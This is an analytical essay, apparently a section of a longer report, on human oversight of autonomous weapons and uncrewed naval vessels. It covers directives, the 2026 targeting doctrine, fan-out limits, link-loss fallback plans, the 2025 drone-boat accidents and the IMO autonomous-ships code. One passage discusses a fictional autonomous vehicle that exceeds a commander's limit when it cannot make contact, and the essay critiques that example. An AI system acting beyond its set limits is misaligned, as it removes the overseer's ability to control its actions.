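Most autonomous weapons need approval from senior officials before development and again before fielding. The directive exempts weapons that defend crewed ships or occupied bases against urgent or massed attacks, as long as an operator supervises them and they select only objects, not people, as targets. Phalanx, Aegis and Patriot fit that description. The exemption makes sense for a weapon that has to be automatic to work at all, but it means that the kind of system with the best-known failures gets less scrutiny from the top. (These weapons still have to go through ordinary testing and approval.)

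The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) ordered the Pentagon to update the directive within 90 days and review it every year. Gallego (2026), a US senator, dates the order to 5 June, which put the deadline in early September. NOTUS's *The U.S. Military's AI Policy Is Up For Debate* reports the same deadline. No public report of a new version seems to have appeared by early December, although the Pentagon could have issued one without announcing it.

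The memorandum calls for faster adoption and fewer barriers, but it also calls for controllability, which it defines as the ability to monitor a system and take corrective action as needed. In a letter to the defence secretary, Gallego asked what safeguards would apply if a revision shortened testing or reduced commanders' ability to exercise judgement.

Written requirements also depend on people to carry them out. The Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, surveyed officials from ten of the Pentagon's more than 300 AI projects. According to KJZZ's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (2026), officials from three of the ten projects didn't know whether anyone would continuously monitor their projects after deployment. The office that helps teach the Pentagon's guidelines had filled only three of its ten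 posts. Ten projects are a small sample, and some were at an early stage, but monitoring is hard to add later if nobody has planned for it.

### The 2026 targeting doctrine

In April 2026, the Pentagon approved a new, unpublished doctrine on how US forces choose their targets. Bloomberg reviewed the document, and NDTV carried Bloomberg's report in June. According to the doctrine, humans now initiate actions, but in the future there will be "systems where AI initiates actions with human monitoring". It adds that the speed of future warfare may require completely autonomous systems.

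Shifting to human monitoring would mean moving from level 5 to level 6 or above on Sheridan and Verplank's scale, so an operator's silence would no longer block an action. The doctrine also warns against relying too much on AI output without human oversight, and it keeps commanders responsible for what happens in their area. But it doesn't supply the ethical guidelines it says such systems need.

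Asked about the change, a Pentagon official said that a human is always in the loop for critical operational decisions and that the department's AI doesn't autonomously select or strike targets. The official was describing current practice, so the statement doesn't contradict the doctrine, which is about the future. It is harder to reconcile with a Phalanx in automatic mode, unless the official didn't count older, rule-based weapons as AI, a distinction that makes little difference to the person at the console.

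The doctrine matters because targeting covers much more than missile defence. A ship's crew switches to automatic because a missile will arrive in seconds. If strike planners do so because enemy planners may be faster, the time limit comes partly from a choice about how fast to operate. AI could also give people more time. Some targeting experts told Bloomberg that software could check proposed targets against public maps and flag anomalies for a human to review.

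### The Senate's proposed rules

On 10 June 2026, the Senate Armed Services Committee finished a draft of the annual defence bill that would write some limits into law. According to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026), the draft keeps the directive's phrase about appropriate human judgement and tries to explain it. Systems would have to allow human supervision, include a way to intervene or terminate, have fail-safes for manual control, give operators adequate monitoring data and keep records of how they selected targets. The draft would also ban AI from deciding to launch a nuclear weapon.

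The rules, as described, don't say how long the operator must have to intervene, so a weapon might comply even if nobody could reach its stop button in time. Developers could close this gap by measuring how long trained crews take to recognise a wrong target and comparing that with the time the weapon allows. The draft's proposed repository of failures and near misses would also help, because shootdowns are too rare to reveal most problems. The draft gives an important role to the Pentagon's operational testing office, though the administration has asked Congress to cut that office's budget by two-thirds.

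The rules are not yet law. A vote to bring the Senate's bill to the floor failed 50 to 46 on 14 July, and the House passed its own version eight days later. Greenberg Traurig's *Defense Readout* (2026) reported in November that staff were negotiating a compromise and the bills would expire on 3 January 2027. The outcome was still open in early December, when Defense Daily's *Pentagon Sets Milestones For Establishing AUTOWARCOM, As NDAA Support Looks Tenuous* described doubts in Congress about a related plan for an autonomous warfare command.

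### Meaningful human control

Campaigners want a stronger standard than appropriate judgement. The British group Article 36 introduced the phrase "meaningful human control" in 2013, and it spread through the international debate without an agreed definition. *Meaningful Human Command* (Hepworth, Assaad and colleagues, 2026) lists four elements that definitions tend to share. Operators need training and clear information, they need a way to intervene and enough time to use it, the system must be predictable and reliable, and someone must be accountable throughout the system's life.

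The philosophers Filippo Santoni de Sio and Jeroen van den Hoven offered a more general account in 2018, with two conditions. The tracking condition requires the system's behaviour to respond to the relevant moral reasons of the people who design and deploy it, and to the facts that bear on those reasons. The tracing condition requires that an outcome be traceable to at least one person in the chain of design and use who understands what the system can do and recognises their own moral responsibility for its effects.

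The Tornado case fails the first condition. The strongest reason not to fire was that the aircraft was friendly, but with no IFF reply and such broad criteria, that fact could not affect the classification. It is also doubtful that the case meets the tracing condition. The crew had legal authority to fire, but the Army had taught them to trust a system whose weaknesses they didn't know. Some testers knew about the misclassifications, but they weren't at the console. A human approved the shot, so approval alone is not enough for meaningful control in this sense.

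A human doesn't always need to approve each shot either. A Phalanx could meet both conditions without such approval if its criteria reliably excluded friendly aircraft and an informed captain switched it on for a short attack. Mecacci, Calvert and Santoni de Sio (2023) apply the same idea to roads in *Human–machine coordination in mixed traffic as a problem of Meaningful Human Control*. They want to keep people in control of automated traffic while minimising what drivers have to do. They also warn that a designer can assign control to someone who lacks the cognitive ability to exercise it, and argue that people who never had a fair chance to do their duty deserve less blame.

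The account is hard to apply in practice because the phrase "responds to moral reasons" doesn't specify a number of seconds or an error rate. Engineers still have to translate it into tests, such as measuring how often the system fires at a friendly aircraft with a dead transponder.

### Meaningful human command

Hepworth and colleagues want to replace control with command. They define meaningful human control as direct oversight of a system's actions by an operator who can intervene, and argue that such control is a liability in war. An operator who must observe a weapon constantly and be able to stop it immediately needs a permanent data link, which an enemy can jam or interfere with. Waiting for a person also gives up the speed that was the reason for using the machine.

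Their alternative is based on mission command, in which a leader tells subordinates what to achieve and why, sets limits, and leaves the method to them. A commander would likewise give a machine an intent, constraints and the conditions under which it must report back. This resembles playbook delegation, but adds that the military chain of command stays responsible for the result. In an earlier version from 2023, Kate Devitt compared such instructions to the advance directives patients write about their medical care.

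Hepworth and colleagues illustrate the idea with a fictional ground vehicle that carries an unconscious soldier to hospital. The vehicle offers three routes. The commander picks a partly hidden one and tells the vehicle to put concealment ahead of speed, and to send a recommendation if a detour would add more than 5% to the journey time. When dust makes the vehicle easier to see, it slows down, which adds 2–3% and needs no permission. Then a fallen tree blocks the track, and the detour would add 7%. The vehicle asks for approval but can't get the message through. It takes the detour anyway, and the commander approves once contact returns.

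The researchers count this as disciplined initiative, and for an ambulance they are probably right, since the soldier might die while the vehicle waited. But the vehicle exceeded a limit because it couldn't reach the person who had set that limit. A weapon designed on the same principle would have more freedom to attack whenever an enemy jammed its link. Directive 3000.09 instead requires a weapon that reaches its limits to stop or consult its operator.

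The story also can't show that the method works, since the vehicle interprets its orders correctly only because the researchers wrote it that way. They still use the story to revise an earlier assessment of which principles of mission command apply to machines, changing "yes and no" to "yes" for intent, orders, initiative and shared understanding. But they accept that a machine can't return a commander's trust, and that nobody has a good way to measure whether it has understood an order.

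Their criticism is strongest against requiring constant supervision, but the tracking and tracing conditions don't require it. Limits set in advance can satisfy both conditions if they are good enough and the commander understands them. Missile defence crews already work this way, since an Aegis doctrine statement is a set of limits that someone writes before the attack.

The Patriot cases show the risk of relying only on limits set in advance. Broad criteria written long before the war contributed to the Tornado's loss, and the Patriot crew had neither the information nor the training to correct them on the day. Limits fail in situations that nobody foresaw when setting them, which is when a person with fresh information is most useful. A weapon may need to cope without its operator when the link is jammed, but that doesn't justify excluding the operator while the link works.

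A designer can combine narrow limits on targets, area and time, set by the commander, with a veto that the operator can use whenever there is time. If the communication link fails, the machine may be allowed to move, hide or return home on its own, but not to choose new targets. Defence against an incoming missile is the difficult exception, because the crew could die if the weapon holds fire. For this case, the commander has to decide in advance whether the weapon may keep firing without contact, and for how long.

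## Supervising uncrewed vessels, many at a time

Owners of uncrewed vessels want one person to look after several machines, whereas a Patriot battery has a whole crew to itself. *Scaling the Uncrewed Fleet*, in Marine Technology News, describes the industry as starting to move that way. The person usually works in a remote operations centre, a site away from the vessels where operators can run some or all of the vessels' functions.

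### Calculating fan-out

Suppose each vessel can safely run for 10 minutes without attention, which is its neglect time, and then needs the watchstander for 2 minutes, which is its interaction time. When she finishes with one vessel, she has 10 minutes before it needs her again, enough to deal with five others. The number she can supervise is therefore

$$\text{fan-out} = \frac{\text{neglect time}}{\text{interaction time}} + 1 = \frac{10}{2} + 1 = 6$$

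Olsen and Wood's *Fan-out* used a slightly different quantity, activity time, which is how long a robot can keep working before it needs a new command. A robot may be able to work alone for longer than anyone would want to leave it unwatched.

Cummings and Mitchell (2008), in *Predicting Controller Capacity in Remote Supervision of Multiple Unmanned Vehicles*, added the time that vehicles spend waiting. A vehicle may wait during an interaction, wait in a queue while the operator helps another, or wait because she has lost track of it and hasn't realised that it needs her. If waiting and regaining awareness add 3 minutes to each interaction, the watchstander's fan-out falls by half:

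$$\text{fan-out} = \frac{10}{2 + 3} + 1 = 3$$

In a simulation of several identical, independent drones, accounting for the time drones spent waiting for the operator cut the predicted number one person could supervise by up to 67%. Lost situation awareness caused most of the delay. Even when the automation left operators only exceptions to handle, the prediction fell by 36%. Better automation shortens the queue, but operators still have to catch up on vehicles they haven't been following.

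Experiments support the general idea but not any particular number. *Crowdsourcing Swarm Manipulation Experiments* (2014) reports that Olsen and Wood's participants, who gave goals to simulated robots in a search task, gained little from each extra robot beyond about eight. Olsen and Wood expected this plateau to depend heavily on the task. In the paper's own online experiments with large swarms of very simple robots, some tasks showed no plateau.

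In a search-and-rescue task, *Plan or not* (2014) put fan-out at 2.30 for a robot that could make its own plans and 1.66 for one that couldn't. Fan-out is 1 divided by the share of the operator's time that one robot takes, so these figures mean one robot took about 43% or 60% of a person's time. The fan-outs are estimated from how much attention a robot needed, and running two at once could be harder than they suggest. *FleetScape* (2026) notes that operators of larger drone fleets have to keep switching between single drones and the whole mission, often across separate camera feeds, data panels and flat maps. This makes it hard to keep the whole fleet in mind.

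### When several vessels need help at once

The equation assumes that the vessels need attention one after another. With six vessels, the watchstander can keep up only if each one needs her just as she finishes with the one before. In practice, a vessel needs her when it meets a trawler or loses an engine, and this can happen to several vessels at once.

If the neglect and interaction times vary randomly around the same averages (following exponential distributions), queueing theory gives an average wait of about 2.8 minutes before she starts to help a vessel, even though she would have nothing to do 19% of the time. That wait is longer than the 120-second budget in the fishing-boat example. With three vessels instead of six, the average wait drops to about 45 seconds.

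Even that calculation assumes that the vessels get into trouble independently. If each lost its satellite position once every 1,000 hours on average, and the failures were unrelated, all six vessels would practically never fail in the same hour. But a single jammer, a squall or a faulty software update could make them fail together. If each then needed two minutes of her time, the last would wait ten minutes.

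Crandall, Cummings and colleagues (2011) warn in *Computing the Effects of Operator Attention Allocation in Human Control of Multiple Robots* that an operator who doesn't attend to the most urgent task in time may cause a catastrophe. They want software to help direct her attention. That would help if the software ranked the vessels correctly, but she would depend on its ranking when she was least able to check it. It is safer to limit her to as many vessels as can run unattended while she deals with the most urgent problem. An employer could measure that limit by making several vessels fail at once in a simulator.

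### What changes at sea

A satellite link can use up the watchstander's time even when it works. If each exchange takes ten seconds longer and a typical problem requires six exchanges, her interaction time rises from 2 minutes to 3. If we ignore waits, her fan-out falls from 6 to about 4.

An enemy can jam the link, the satellite navigation signals or both. The defence company Leidos says its uncrewed vessel Seahawk can switch to other communication paths if the main one fails. In testing, the vessel reached its assigned waypoints without GPS, according to ExecutiveBiz's *Leidos Seahawk, Sea Hunter Demonstrate Navy Capabilities* (2026). A second communication path protects well against a broken antenna, but less well against an enemy who can jam both paths. ExecutiveBiz doesn't say how long the test lasted or how far the vessel strayed from its intended track.

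The international collision regulations date from 1972 and were written with a crewed bridge in mind. They require every vessel to keep a proper lookout by sight and hearing. Cameras and microphones can collect the same sights and sounds, but a person or software still has to recognise a faint foghorn or guess that a yacht's crew hasn't noticed the vessel. If software does this, the watchstander has to judge whether it is right. The navigators in van de Merwe's experiment needed extra time to read an automated system's reasoning, and an operator with several vessels has less time for each.

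Ocean passages can also be very quiet. In 2026, Seahawk's sister vessel Sea Hunter travelled more than 2,000 nautical miles autonomously from Hawaii to San Diego, which would take over eight days at 10 knots. If each vessel on such a trip needed two minutes of attention every five hours, the fan-out equation would give the absurd result that one operator could supervise 151 of them. But after five hours without checking a vessel, she would know very little about it. If she needed 20 minutes to catch up each time, the figure would fall below 15, and she would still struggle to stay alert between calls.

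Leidos reports more than 14,000 hours of safe autonomous operation by its vessels and software. That is about 19 months for one vessel running continuously. Even if "safe" means no accidents, the true accident rate could still be fairly high. If accidents happened once per 5,000 hours on average, there would be about a 6% chance of having none in 14,000 hours.

### What a vessel should do when its link fails

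The operator has to decide before departure what a vessel will do if its link fails, because nobody can send it instructions after that. The vessel first has to detect the failure. The shore station could send a short signal every few seconds, and the vessel could treat the link as lost after missing several. A longer wait keeps the vessel from interrupting its work whenever a wave blocks the antenna, but it may meanwhile keep heading for a hazard that the watchstander is trying to steer it away from.

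It can then become more cautious in stages. The times in this example for open water are invented.

| Time since last contact | What the vessel does |
|---|---|
| 10 seconds | Tries its other links and stays on the approved route |
| 1 minute | Slows down and stops any task that needs approval |
| 10 minutes | Goes to a waiting area that the watchstander chose before departure |
| 12 hours, or sooner if fuel runs low | Heads for an agreed port or ship |

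While the link is down, the vessel should keep avoiding traffic and recording its decisions. The watchstander's screen should show that the link is lost and run the same clock as the vessel. She can then predict where the vessel is going and warn nearby ships, because she has the plan it follows without the link.

A naval vessel needs a less predictable plan for losing contact. If it always returns to the ship that controls it, an enemy could jam the link and follow it there. The limits on weapons that have lost contact also apply to armed vessels.

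Links can also fail in only one direction. Suppose the watchstander orders a 20-degree turn to port, gets no acknowledgement and repeats the order. If the vessel received both orders and only its replies were lost, it turns 40 degrees. She can avoid this by ordering a heading, such as 270 degrees, instead of a change of heading. Her software should also number each order so that the vessel can ignore duplicates. Each order should have an expiry time too, because an order to turn away from a ferry could cause a collision if it arrives five minutes late.

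When contact returns, the vessel should send the watchstander a short report rather than its whole log, covering what it is doing now, whether anything is urgent, what it did while out of contact, and what has changed. A useful report might read: "Holding in the western waiting area. Nothing needs a decision for 30 minutes. Out of contact for 52 minutes. Turned north once to avoid a trawler. Ignored two expired orders. The forward camera has failed." The vessel should then wait for her to approve a route or take over, rather than resume its old task. If an outage has affected all her vessels, she can compare how soon each one needs a decision and see which can wait.

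### The drone-boat accidents of 2025

Two US Navy tests off California went wrong within weeks of each other in 2025. On 23 June, a support boat was towing an uncrewed boat out of Channel Islands Harbor when the uncrewed boat's engine started. It sped past the support boat and capsized it, throwing the captain into the water. Rescuers recovered the captain, who declined medical attention. In DefenseScoop's *Navy experiment cut short after unmanned vessel flipped a support boat*, a Navy spokesperson said an "inadvertent command" had turned on the engine.

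Reuters reported that in July a drone boat stalled during another test. While officials tried to fix a software problem, a second drone boat hit its starboard side, vaulted over its deck and landed back in the water. The Maritime Executive's *New Video Shows Rare Drone-on-Drone Boat Collision off California* (2025) identified the boats from the video, the stalled one as a Saronic Corsair and the other as a BlackSea Technologies GARC.

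An unnamed person with direct knowledge of the matter told Reuters that faulty software and people's mistakes had both contributed to the two accidents. One problem, according to this source, was that the boats' own systems and the external autonomy software had failed to communicate properly. The Navy and both manufacturers declined to comment, so the causes are only partly clear.

| Kind of failure | Capsized support boat | Collision |
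|---|---|---|
| Software | The unnamed source says software failures contributed | Officials were working on a software problem when the second boat hit |
| Communication | The boat received a command that nobody intended | Nobody has said whether the moving boat had any information about the stalled one |
| Operator | The source blames human error in part, but the Navy did not say whether a person sent the command | The source blames human error in part, but nobody has said what the error was |

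The Maritime Executive attributes the inadvertent command to a human participant, which goes further than the Navy's statement. The communication breakdowns the source described were between programs, which is a different problem from losing the link to shore. The Pentagon's Defense Innovation Unit also paused a contract with L3Harris, which supplied autonomy software for some of the vessels. The pause doesn't establish that the software was at fault, and L3Harris said it stood behind its product.

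The stall only partly explains the collision, because the moving boat should have avoided the stalled one. Its sensors may have missed the stalled boat, its software may have assumed that the other boat would keep moving, or a person may have been steering. GARCs can run autonomously or by remote control, and it is unclear from the reports which mode the moving boat was in, or whether the people dealing with the stalled boat were also meant to be watching the moving one. If they were, both boats needed their attention at the same time, and a fan-out calculation leaves out such overlaps.

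Engineers can guard against some accidents without knowing their exact cause. A physical switch that disconnects a towed boat's engine controls would protect the towing crew from an unintended engine command, whether it came from a mistaken click, a software fault or a mix-up between two programs. A stalled boat could similarly broadcast its position and automatically slow every other boat in the test.

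### Seahawk and the Theodore Roosevelt

On 14 October 2026, Hung Cao, the acting Navy secretary, announced that a US carrier strike group had deployed with a large uncrewed surface vessel for the first time. The group consists of the aircraft carrier USS Theodore Roosevelt and its escorts. Bloomberg's *Carrier strike group deploys with uncrewed ship in US Navy first* (2026) cited an unnamed person identifying the vessel as Seahawk, which is 42 metres long and weighs 145 tons. Bloomberg reports that the group left San Diego in late September, while The Maritime Executive's *Unmanned Vessel Deploys With Carrier Strike Group for the First Time* gives the date as 8 October.

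The vessel's identity was already public. Leidos had identified it as Seahawk in September, and the Navy had published Plummer (2026), *Theodore Roosevelt Carrier Strike Group Trains with Unmanned Surface Vessel*, an April photograph of a sailor operating it by local remote control. So people do sometimes drive it directly, although its designers meant it to run for months without a crew.

The Navy hasn't disclosed what equipment Seahawk carries on this deployment. The vessel was unarmed when Leidos delivered it in 2021, and its main purpose was to carry surveillance equipment and a sonar for tracking submarines. Cao invited the audience to "imagine having more guns out there", but that doesn't establish that Seahawk now has any. The Navy also doesn't seem to have said publicly how many people supervise the vessel, which ship they are on, or which decisions need their approval.

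Breaking Defense's *A Navy carrier is about to deploy with a robot ship* reports that the Navy did not answer questions about what it wanted to test. Bradley Martin, a retired Navy captain at the research organisation RAND, expected the Navy to examine how reliably ships could communicate with Seahawk and whether to keep it close or send it over the horizon. Seahawk would be more useful as a scout if it were far ahead, but its operators would find it harder to intervene and would depend more on links that an enemy could jam.

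Shephard's *Who commands the uncrewed systems when the mothership goes down?* raises the harder problem of what happens if an enemy sinks the ship that controls an uncrewed vessel. Another ship then needs the authority, equipment and codes to take over, and a record of the vessel's current orders. The vessel must also be able to tell the new commander from an impostor.

A list of which ships take over command, agreed before departure, would help, but the vessel can't easily tell whether a silent ship has been sunk or jammed. Suppose it accepts orders from a second destroyer after ten minutes of silence from the first. If the first was only out of contact, both crews may believe they are in command. The vessel should obey only one of them, tell both which one that is, and require the first to ask for control back.

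The Navy has not published an answer, and in February 2026 its top officer, Admiral Daryl Caudle, was still working out the wider question of how to organise uncrewed systems across the fleet. The Navy needs to decide soon because the number of its small uncrewed vessels grew from four to hundreds during 2025, as Fletcher reported in Military Times in January 2026.

### One operator and three boats

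MarineLink's *When it Comes to Autonomous Boats* describes a recent demonstration, organised by the Pentagon's Joint Staff, in which one operator directed three MARTAC Devil Ray boats to swarm a target. The operator was either in the loop or on the loop. According to the article, one system usually needs many operators, who take up bunks and supplies on a ship.

The demonstration shows that one person can direct three boats, at least briefly. MarineLink doesn't report the date, how long the run lasted, how busy the operator was, whether anyone else stood ready to help, or what happened if a boat failed. Swarming one target may be easier than supervising three separate voyages, because a single command can apply to every boat. The watchstander's three vessels might be in different weather, near different ships and doing different jobs.

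### The international code for autonomous ships

The International Maritime Organization (IMO), the United Nations agency for shipping, adopted its first safety code for autonomous ships in May 2026. The code took effect on 1 July but is not mandatory. According to the U.S. Coast Guard's *Adoption of the International Code for the Safety of Maritime Autonomous Surface Ships* (2026), it covers cargo ships of 500 gross tonnage or more. The IMO also encourages governments to apply it to smaller ones where feasible. The code exempts warships, so it doesn't cover the Navy's vessels.

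MarineLink's *IMO Outlines Plans for Binding Rules for Autonomous Ships* reports that in December 2026 an IMO committee was due to start planning how to collect experience with the code. IMO expects to adopt a mandatory version by July 2030, to take effect in January 2032.

The full text, in IMO's *Report of the Maritime Safety Committee on Its 111th Session* (2026), requires a human master, the person in charge of a ship, to be responsible at all times. The master may work from a remote operations centre, but should be on board if anyone else is. A ship can have several masters during a voyage but only one at a time. Remote operators need qualifications at least equal to the existing international standards for seafarers, plus training in remote operation.

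Under the code, a ship that leaves its planned operating conditions should enter a predefined fallback state. A poor or lost connection can also trigger a fallback state. Overrides should be simple, work immediately and be independent of the systems they control. Only one location should have control at any moment, and both the ship and the centre should show which one it is. This helps prevent the kind of confusion that preceded the McCain collision. Ships should keep records of automated decisions for at least 30 days.

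A centre may run several ships, and the code sets no limit on how many one operator can supervise. Each ship needs its own document setting minimum staffing, and the centre needs an overall watchkeeping plan approved by the relevant national authorities. Screens that show alerts for several ships should group them by ship and let an operator pass some ships to a colleague. The code also classes an abnormal situation that affects more than one ship as an alarm, which would cover a jammer or a faulty update.

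Some of the code's requirements will be hard to meet. Operators should "always be able and prepared to take over", and should have "ample time" to understand the situation first. The code doesn't specify how long is ample, and research on vigilance suggests that people can't stay prepared through a long, quiet watch just because a rule requires it. The code calls for duties that keep operators attentive but leaves the method to the companies.

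It also lets authorities count remote work as time at sea when operators renew their certificates. That is convenient for the centres, but it could worsen the loss of skill Bainbridge feared, because operators might keep their certificates for years without handling a ship in person.

An example in the chapter on approvals may be the most useful provision for the watchstander. If a centre has approval for operators to control one ship and its owner adds a second, the authority may need to review the assumptions behind the approval. A sensible review would test whether a tired operator with a slow link can respond to both ships in time when they get into trouble at once.
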